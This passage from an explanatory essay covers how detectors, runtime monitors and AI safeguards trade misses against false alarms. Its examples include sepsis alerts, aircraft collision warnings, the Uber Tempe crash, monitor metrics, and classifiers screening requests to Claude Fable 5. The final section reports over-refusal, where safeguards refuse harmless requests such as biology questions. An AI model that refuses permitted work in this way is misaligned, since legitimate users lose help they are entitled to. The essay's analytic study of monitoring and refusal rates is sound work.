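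A safety analysis can set the cap on misses, as with Pai's budget for No Entry signs that an aircraft's software fails to detect. The cap on alarms usually depends on the workload of the people who respond to them. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* examines software that tells hospital staff which patients might benefit from palliative care, and treats alerts on 5 to 20 percent of eligible patients as a reasonable workload. At 10 percent, each model would have raised about six alerts a day, and the models could then be compared by how much good those alerts would do.

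A cap on false alarms still implies a judgement about how many false alarms a miss is worth. An organisation that accepts the lax detector because of its cap is acting as if a miss were less bad than 1,000 false alarms, even if nobody has considered the question. The implied ratio also changes as hazards become more or less common, while the cap stays the same. Caps make sense when they reflect a real limit, such as the number of nurses on a ward, but a round number that nobody has compared with the consequences can do a lot of harm.

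### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use the cost rule to score a whole prediction model. They ask at what probability of disease a doctor would want to act, and call this the threshold probability, *p<sub>t</sub>*. Net benefit, as *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines it, is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

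where *TP* is the number of true alerts, *FP* the number of false ones and *n* the number of patients. The last fraction is the price of a false alert. A doctor who would treat at a 5 percent risk considers an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, so each false alert cancels one nineteenth of a true one. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, and researchers usually plot the score over a range of thresholds because doctors differ.

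The value of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depends heavily on how a false alert is weighed against a missed case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a model made by Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software. They used 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis, while the software ran without showing its alerts to staff. At the setting that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62 percent of the sepsis cases and raised no alert in 87.6 percent of the other stays. It therefore raised about 650 true alerts and 3,830 false ones, or six false alerts for every true one. The net benefit is calculated from these figures and the weight given to a false alert.

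| Threshold probability | False alerts that cancel one true alert | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +14 |
| 10% | 9 | +7 |
| 20% | 4 | −10 |

A hospital willing to accept 19 false alerts for each true one gains the equivalent of 14 true alerts per 1,000 stays with no false alerts, but one that would accept only four false alerts for each true one is better off without the model.

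These results count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, for each hourly prediction, whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. On this count there were 24 false alerts for every true one, so the net benefit is negative even at a threshold of 5 percent. They consider the count by stay too optimistic, partly because it ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis received earlier in their stay. But the hourly count depends on the time window that the researchers choose.

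Net benefit can also leave out the harm of a delayed alarm. Conway, Jungquist and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Prolonged Apnea During Nurse-Administered Procedural Sedation*, studied alarms for sedated patients who stop breathing. Some nurses set the alarm to sound after 15 seconds and others after 30. Using 384 pauses in breathing, 180 of which lasted more than 30 seconds, the team trained a model to predict at 15 seconds whether a pause would last beyond 30. The model had a higher net benefit than the 15-second alarm at thresholds between 30 and 50 percent, but a lower one than the 30-second alarm at thresholds between 70 and 80 percent. The 30-second alarm can hardly be false, because any pause that reaches 30 seconds counts as long. But it leaves the patient without help for another 15 seconds, and net benefit does not include this delay because it counts only true and false alerts.

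### Conformal risk control

A threshold that performs well on test data may have done so by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to allow for this that works with any model. The developer collects *n* calibration cases for which the right answer is known and chooses a loss, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 otherwise. A setting *λ* controls how cautious the system is, and a higher *λ* must never increase the loss in any case. The developer then chooses the lowest *λ* that satisfies

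$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration cases, *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the acceptable average loss. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. The expected loss on the next real case is then at most *α*.

The hypothetical pedestrian detector missed 10 of 500 pedestrians, or 2 percent, at a confidence threshold of 0.3. To guarantee an expected miss rate of at most 2 percent, the car maker must add one more case and count it as a miss. That makes 11 misses in 501 cases, or 2.2 percent, so the threshold is too high. The car maker would have to lower it until the detector missed no more than nine of the 500 pedestrians.

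With 100 calibration hazards and no misses, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 101. A limit of one in a billion would require almost a billion calibration hazards, so the method is limited by the same shortage of rare events that makes accident rates slow to measure.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut. They defined the loss as the share of polyp pixels the software missed, set its limit at 10 percent, and used 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread roughly evenly around the average, nearly half of the splits exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over the choice of calibration data as well as over new cases (*Theoretical Foundations of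 Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A hospital that calibrates its software once therefore has no assurance that its own miss rate will be below the limit.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which *MultiRisk* (2025) informally explains as all the cases, including the new one, being equally likely to occur in any order. Independent random draws from the same conditions meet this requirement. If the calibration images were taken by day and the new image at night, the requirement fails because the lighting shows which image came last. Successive frames from a single drive are also a problem, since they resemble one another more than they resemble frames from the next drive. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) says that data may break the assumption in practice, and extends the method to such data.

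Conformal risk control does not determine how to trade missed hazards against false alarms. A car that braked constantly would satisfy any limit on missed pedestrians. If the loss includes both errors, it no longer falls steadily as the system becomes more cautious, because misses decrease while false alarms increase. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. Their fix replaces each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at that setting or any more cautious one. In a safe scene, the most cautious setting raises a false alarm, so the modified loss counts a false alarm at every setting, which makes it useless for this trade-off. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that the chosen setting hardly changes when one case is added or removed. A steadily falling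 loss is only one way to achieve stability, so a loss that includes both errors may still be usable.

### Scores that hide the choice

Developers can also choose a threshold by maximising a single score that combines precision and recall. The most common is the F-beta score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times \text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A *β* above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. Researchers often choose *β* = 3 for safety because misses are more serious than false alarms, but few readers could say how many false alarms then count as much as one miss. The number depends on how well the detector is already doing. It is about nine when the score is close to 1 and 19 when the score is 0.5.

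*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor for an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway while taxiing. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft will stray more than 5 metres from that line in the next three seconds. It forecasts a range of possible deviations, and developers can make it more cautious by basing the warning on a more pessimistic part of the range. These are the average results for the paper's best model at three settings.

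| Setting | Missed violations | False alarms | F-beta score (*β* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 131 | 1,677 | 0.994 |
| 0.975 | 78 | 2,190 | 0.994 |
| 0.995 | 17 | 4,026 | 0.992 |

The most cautious setting misses about an eighth as many violations as the least cautious, but raises more than twice as many false alarms. The score hardly changes because both differences are small compared with the tens of thousands of violations that the model predicts correctly. The most cautious setting adds about 20 false alarms for each miss it avoids, but a miss lowers the score only as much as nine false alarms do, so the least cautious setting scores slightly higher. Sharifi and colleagues describe false alarms as mostly an inconvenience, such as a delayed flight, and a developer who agreed might well prefer the most cautious setting.

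The area under the ROC curve covers every threshold, so it hides the choice. In the example of a million cases, the choice between the two detectors depends only on the leftmost hundredth of the plot, where the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. A detector could be much better or worse there without noticeably changing the area.

A model can have a high area under the ROC curve even when most of its alerts are wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found areas between 0.82 and 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, for the sepsis model in 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. The same study reports that few of the alerts were right and that they were a heavy burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an area of 0.86 when they counted each stay once but only 0.62 when they counted the hourly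 predictions. Flores and colleagues add that the area ignores calibration, because it measures how well a model would do with its probabilities already corrected.

A similar problem affects curves that plot a model's accuracy against the share of questions it answers. *Investigating the Failure Modes of the AUC metric* (Mishra, Arunkumar and Baral, 2022) compared two sizes of the language model BERT on film reviews. The smaller model had the greater area under the curve, but the larger model was more accurate when both answered only the questions they were most confident about. A safety-critical system would normally operate in that part of the curve.

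### Collision warnings in aircraft

Aircraft designers have dealt openly with this trade-off for decades. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Earlier instructions give the pilot more time to move away, but they also interrupt more flights that would have passed safely. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) lists time thresholds for these instructions ranging from 15 seconds before the closest approach at low altitude to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet, and describes them as a compromise between protection and unnecessary alerts. Near airports, where aircraft often fly close together, a 35-second threshold would produce far too many unnecessary alerts.

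Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they set penalties and had a computer work out the rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. Engineers model how two aircraft are likely to move from one second to the next, and assign a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert. The computer works backwards from the closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected total penalty for each situation in the model. In flight, the system looks up the action in a table of these results.

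Unlike the simple cost rule, which treats each decision as the last chance to act, ACAS X compares alerting now with waiting another second for better information. Waiting is sensible if the other aircraft may be about to level off and there is still time to escape, but it becomes more dangerous as the aircraft get closer.

Raising the penalty for an alert makes the system alert less often and increases the collision risk. Designers can therefore try many penalties, simulate each version, and choose among the resulting pairs of collision risk and alert rate. In practice they set the penalty partly by tuning, since nobody knows how much harm interrupting a pilot does. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that their approach is both safer than TCAS and interrupts pilots less. Moving a threshold could not achieve this, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The result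 comes from simulated encounters, so it holds in real flight only if those encounters are realistic.

### Braking too late and braking for nothing

In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

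The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called action suppression, because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software then calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. It was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision entirely, so 0.2 seconds before the impact it only sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently.

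The delay might have been reasonable if an attentive person had been ready to brake, but the operator had been watching a video on a phone, and the car gave no warning during the delay. The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, so the false-alarm settings were only part of the explanation. The settings were still a serious error, because the designers had programmed the car not to brake hard when it could not avoid a collision, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

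Unnecessary braking has also led to a recall and a federal investigation. In autumn 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. The danger, according to the recall notice, was a rear-end collision, although Tesla knew of no crashes. A few months later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 416,000 newer Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of sudden braking. Complaints do not establish how often a fault occurs, because most drivers never file one and some may misjudge what happened.

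The agency's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires tests for both missed hazards and false alarms. A car must stop for vehicles and pedestrians, and it must also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without the system adding more than 0.25 g of braking. The false-alarm tests can catch a system that mistakes common metal objects for obstacles. But they do not measure a false-alarm rate, and a car that braked needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass.

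### When false alarms reduce safety

In a car that brakes by itself, false alarms as well as misses are dangerous whenever another vehicle is close behind. If one needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a crash as bad as one caused by a miss, then a miss is at most 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even if passengers' comfort counts for nothing. The strict detector in the example would then, at best, prevent as much harm as it causes.

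When people have to respond to alarms, false alarms also reduce safety by causing alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many alarms start to ignore them or respond slowly. Conway and colleagues cite research linking alarm fatigue to the deaths of hospital patients. A small loss of attention can cancel the advantage of a more sensitive detector. The strict detector catches 99 hazards and the lax one 90, but the strict one raises about nine times as many alarms. If staff respond to every alarm from the lax detector but to fewer than 91 percent of those from the strict one, they will respond to fewer hazards with the strict detector. The simple cost rule leaves out this effect because it treats each alarm separately, and fatigue depends on the total number of alarms.

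Hospitals often let staff temporarily silence repeated alerts, which reduces the burden but can hide a real emergency. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this for the sepsis model by muting it for eight hours after each alert. The area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which silences the warning when it is needed. Staff never saw the alerts, so the simulation measures only the effect of muting and excludes any additional harm from staff paying less attention.

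## Measuring runtime monitors and language-model safeguards

A runtime monitor makes the same two kinds of error as a detector, but the harm they do depends on the network it monitors. A monitor that cannot recognise fog does no harm if the network works well in fog, but it is useless if the network fails only in fog. Engineers therefore have to measure the monitor and the network together.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

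*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* uses three metrics together. Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the performance lost to the monitor.

The definitions rely on two scores for each prediction. The safety return, *R<sup>S</sup>*, adds up how safe the system is at every later moment of the trip, and the mission return, *R<sup>M</sup>*, adds up its progress with its task. Let *f* be the network alone, (*f*, *m*) the network with its monitor, and *f\** an ideal network that always makes the best prediction. Then

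$$\text{Safety Gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\right]$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\right]$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the operating domain, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Adding the first two lines cancels the term for the monitored system:

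$$\text{Safety Gain} + \text{Residual Hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_f\right]$$

The right-hand side is the hazard of the network without a monitor, so the total is the same for every monitor tested on the same network and data. A better monitor increases Safety Gain and reduces Residual Hazard by the same amount.

Testers estimate the returns using a labelled dataset and a simplified scoring rule, because nobody can foresee every consequence of each prediction, as an exact calculation would require. In the simplest rule, the safety return is 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the prediction, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the network is right and the monitor rejects the prediction, and 1 otherwise.

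Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 10 |
| Right predictions | 100 | 850 |

The average safety return is 0.95 without the monitor, 0.99 with it, and 1 for an ideal network. Safety Gain is therefore 0.04 and Residual Hazard is 0.01, which add up to the original error rate of 0.05. Availability Cost is 0.10, because the monitor rejects 100 predictions that the system could have used. The monitor also rejects 40 wrong predictions, so the system has to manage without its network for 140 of the 1,000 predictions, which is more often than Availability Cost indicates.

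Even a monitor that rejects predictions at random can have a positive Safety Gain. If it rejected 14 percent of them, it would reject about 7 of the 50 wrong ones, for a Safety Gain of 0.007. A tester can check for this by comparing the monitor's recall with its false-alarm rate. Recall is Safety Gain divided by the share of predictions that are wrong, and the false-alarm rate is Availability Cost divided by the share that are right. If the two rates are equal, the monitor is no better than chance. Here recall is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10.5 percent.

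### How the scoring rule changes the result

*Unifying Evaluation* applies the three quantities to three tasks and scores each task in two ways. The first task is classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, with the lighting altered in some of them. One monitor uses features from inside the classifier to check whether an image resembles the training images. The other uses features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives the results when a hazard means a wrong prediction, and its last two columns can be calculated from the other three.

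| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |
| Auto-encoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |

The monitor based on the classifier's features rejects correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate, so on this test it does no better than random rejection. The auto-encoder monitor does better than chance, but it rejects nearly half of the correct predictions.

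The alternative rule treats every image with altered lighting as a hazard, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. The auto-encoder monitor again has a much higher Safety Gain, because its features better reveal changes in brightness. But since the rule does not depend on the network's predictions, the monitor would get the same score if the network were perfect in bad light, or if it often failed in good light.

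The second task is emergency braking in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car should stop when its detector finds someone in a critical area ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible. The experiment consists of 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing parts of the image.

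| What counts as a hazard | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in one image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks excellent when scored image by image, catching three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejecting only 6.5 percent of all images. In the driving simulations, it prevents half of the collisions but cuts the car's driving time by 80 percent. Without the monitor, about 15 percent of the simulations, or roughly eight runs, ended in a collision, so it prevented about four collisions.

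Availability Cost differs so much because one false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If each image had an independent 6.5 percent chance of causing a false alarm, only about a quarter of runs would get through the first 20 of their 220 time steps without one. The simulation probably exaggerates the loss of availability, since a real car could drive on after a needless stop. It also assumes that the car stops instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be on a road.

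In the third task, a drone that has lost its position must land in a city. A network labels each part of the camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and proposes circular landing zones. The monitor re-examines these zones at full resolution and rejects any that contain road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

Availability is irrelevant in such an emergency, so the paper reports only the other two quantities. Scoring each proposed zone separately gives a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. Scoring the place where the drone actually lands gives 0.108 and 0.212. The first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0.320, so the raw numbers are not comparable. The monitor removes about 80 percent of the total hazard under the first scoring rule and only a third under the second.

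Rejecting a good landing zone can be dangerous, because the drone may have no other safe zone and may parachute onto a road. Scoring each zone separately ignores this danger, since it counts only the dangerous zones that the monitor accepts. Scoring the final landing place includes it, so the Safety Gain for an image can be negative. If a system has a safe fallback, a wrong rejection reduces only its availability, but engineers have to establish whether it has one for each system.

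Later work has adopted the three quantities partly because they can account for such differences. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a driving monitor and criticizes accuracy, precision and recall for treating every misperception as equally hazardous.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). This approach assumes that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that testers should count how many wrong predictions a monitor catches, whether or not the input is familiar.

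One of their examples is an image classifier that is right on 93.7 percent of ordinary test images and on 80.4 percent of the same images after moderate brightening. If a test included 10,000 images of each kind and a monitor rejected exactly the brightened ones, the monitor would have a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But it would reject 8,040 right predictions along with 1,960 wrong ones, and it would accept 630 wrong predictions on the ordinary images. Over all 20,000 images, its Safety Gain would be 0.098, its Residual Hazard 0.032 and its Availability Cost 0.402.

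There is also no obvious point at which an input becomes unfamiliar. As the images get brighter, the classifier's accuracy falls from 80 to 55 and then 38 percent. With a labelled test set, it is much easier to tell whether a prediction is wrong than whether an input is unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered images and images manipulated to fool the network. They found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that these scores did not show which monitor was best at catching errors. They also improved the monitors by removing the training images that the network got wrong, so that the monitors did not learn to accept them.

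Counting errors has a weakness too, because it covers only the conditions in the test set. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might still help in conditions that nobody thought to test. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, provide some evidence on both points. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they combined it with three monitors:

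- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operating domain.
- The image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation and two other properties of the image are within the range of the training data.
- The network monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those from its correct detections.

The team first used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Under a strict requirement for locating the runway, the network made an error on 20.2 percent of the images. The last two columns below are again calculated from the published figures.

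| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images with errors rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors have similar Safety Gains, but the position and image monitors are hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the network monitor rejects images much more often when the network is wrong than when it is right. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, though judging the position monitor by error detection is a little unfair. An aircraft outside the operating domain is in conditions for which nobody has validated the network, so rejecting its images may be right even when the network finds the runway.

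Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random, each at the rate at which one of the actual monitors rejects errors, would together also catch about half of the errors.

The results were very different when the team added blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness to the images. With the mildest noise, the network made errors on 31.9 percent of images. The image monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting practically every image, for an Availability Cost of 0.679. The network monitor, which had performed best on normal images, had a Safety Gain of only 0.039. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6 percent of images, and the network monitor reduced that by less than 5 percentage points.

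Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for damaged images because such damage is rare. They still conclude that monitors like these reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn that the trade-off with the highest recall may not be the best for safety. They consider it more important to miss few hazards than to have a large area under the ROC curve, but too many false alarms make a system too slow and lead its operators to distrust it.

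The review also criticises researchers who treat unfamiliar inputs as unsafe. It describes a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but a neural network may be very uncertain there, although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image would stop the robot unnecessarily.

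Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for a monitor before building it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given recall. They add that few papers report how long a monitor takes to run, and even fewer report its longest possible delay. A correct alarm that comes too late to brake is a missed hazard, but a test on stored images would count it as a success.

### When a better driver makes the car less safe

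Testing a whole vehicle takes so long that developers would like to test its parts separately. They could measure how often the network causes a dangerous situation and what share of these situations the monitor fails to resolve, then multiply the two. If a network would crash once every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 percent of crashes, the car should crash once every 10,000 kilometres. After retraining the network, the developers would only have to measure again how often it causes dangerous situations.

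This works only if the monitor remains equally effective after the network changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive, and paired each with the same monitor. The monitor, which contained no machine learning, used a laser scanner to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if the car was about to hit one.

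*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the basic way to test a monitor, which is to run the same scenarios with and without it. Terrosi and colleagues used 2,400 scenarios: 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each. They recorded every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before impact. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same danger.

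The second and fifth versions of the network give the clearest comparison. These are the results with twice the normal number of other vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18 percent more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so the share of its crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 25 to 40 percent. This increase more than cancelled the improvement in driving.

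At the other three traffic levels, the monitored car was also 4 to 14 percent less safe with the fifth version than with the second. A developer who assumed that the monitor's effectiveness was constant would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

To compare two versions of a system, developers need the Residual Hazard, which here is the crash rate with the monitor switched on. Safety Gain alone would not have revealed the problem. It fell from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes per kilometre in the heavier traffic, but it would also fall if the network improved so much that the monitor had few crashes left to prevent.

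Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that this happens often. Their car was far worse than any real product, crashing every few kilometres even at its best, and they followed only one course of training. The monitored car did become safer between the first version and the fifth. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version, although in the experiment it could not cause any, for example by braking in front of another car. The study still shows that improving the network can make a monitored car less safe, so developers cannot assume otherwise in a safety argument. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the complete system whenever they change the network, which is much more work than testing the parts separately.

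### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Developers of language models also use runtime monitors. Separate classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released to the public in 2026, for certain risky subjects. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, these subjects include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the building of advanced AI. The system can refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

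For a language-model safeguard, a missed hazard is a harmful request that the system answers. A false alarm, which developers call over-refusal, is a harmless request that it refuses. Either rate means little without the other, because a model could avoid all missed hazards by refusing every request, or all false alarms by answering every request.

Both rates also depend heavily on the test requests. A tester can measure refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to forbidden subjects, or write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The written requests show more clearly where a model refuses unnecessarily, but users send such requests much less often. A hypothetical classifier with two settings illustrates the size of this effect.

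| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Difficult harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Permissive | 5% | 0.1% | 3% |

Suppose the model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The cautious setting answers 10 of the harmful requests and the permissive setting answers 50. On ordinary traffic, the cautious setting refuses about 40,000 more harmless requests, or 1,000 for each harmful answer prevented. Someone who applied the refusal rates for difficult requests to ordinary traffic would instead calculate about 22,500 refusals for each harmful answer prevented, and might wrongly reject the cautious setting.

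If the harmful requests in a test are all blatant, the classifier will catch a larger share of them than it would in use. Developers also often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model makes errors too.

A model that rarely refuses requests on some subjects may still refuse many on others. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the company's safety tests, reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for requests about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. It also reports that the models' responses on suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Anthropic says it largely addressed this by changing the instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app. A single average over all subjects could have hidden that decline.

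At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards, including the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, cautious, that they were stricter than ideal, and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. This is one writer's impression and gives no rate, but it is compatible with the system card, because a biologist could meet frequent refusals while the average user hardly noticed any.

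A change in either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate is hard to interpret without the other. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The classifiers may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or Anthropic may have made them less cautious, so that they let more harmful requests through. Distinguishing these explanations would require both rates, measured on the same requests.

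Passing a request to a weaker model complicates the measurement further. A refusal gives the user nothing, but an answer from Opus 4.8 may be nearly as useful as one from Fable 5, or useless if the task is too difficult for it. The mission return would therefore lie between 0 and 1. The safety return might also be less than 1, since a weaker model can still give a harmful answer. Counting every transfer as a refusal would overstate the Availability Cost, and ignoring transfers would understate it.

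### Different strictness for different users

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. It offers Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not design Mythos to be "safe for general use". The next pair also shares a model. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added.

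Only some test results apply to both products. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would misbehave at a similar rate. It could not infer Fable 5's refusal rate from Mythos 5's, because Fable 5's classifiers cause refusals that Mythos 5 users never encounter.

A more harmful miss justifies a lower threshold for acting, so a more capable model may need stricter safeguards. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity. Its classifiers still block some harmless and borderline requests, and they are more likely to trigger than those on Anthropic's Opus 5.

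The appropriate strictness also depends on who uses the model, and a safeguard that is reasonable for the public can be far too strict for security specialists. Suppose the invented classifier, at its cautious setting, receives a million requests from the public, of which 100 are harmful. It stops 99 of these and refuses about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for each harmful answer it prevents. Now suppose a million requests come from vetted security specialists, and only 10 are harmful. Because specialists work on subjects that look dangerous, the 12 percent refusal rate for difficult requests applies to nearly everything they ask. The classifier stops about 10 harmful requests and refuses about 120,000 harmless ones, or about 12,000 for each harmful answer it prevents.

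Removing the classifiers for vetted users makes the vetting part of the safety system. Vetting can miss a hazard by admitting someone with bad intentions, or raise a false alarm by turning away a legitimate researcher. The calculation assumes that only one request in 100,000 from the specialists is harmful, or 10 in a million. A single malicious user who sent 1,000 requests would raise that to about 1,010 in a million, and the classifier would then refuse only about 120 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented.

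## Safe-distance rules and the cost of worst-case assumptions

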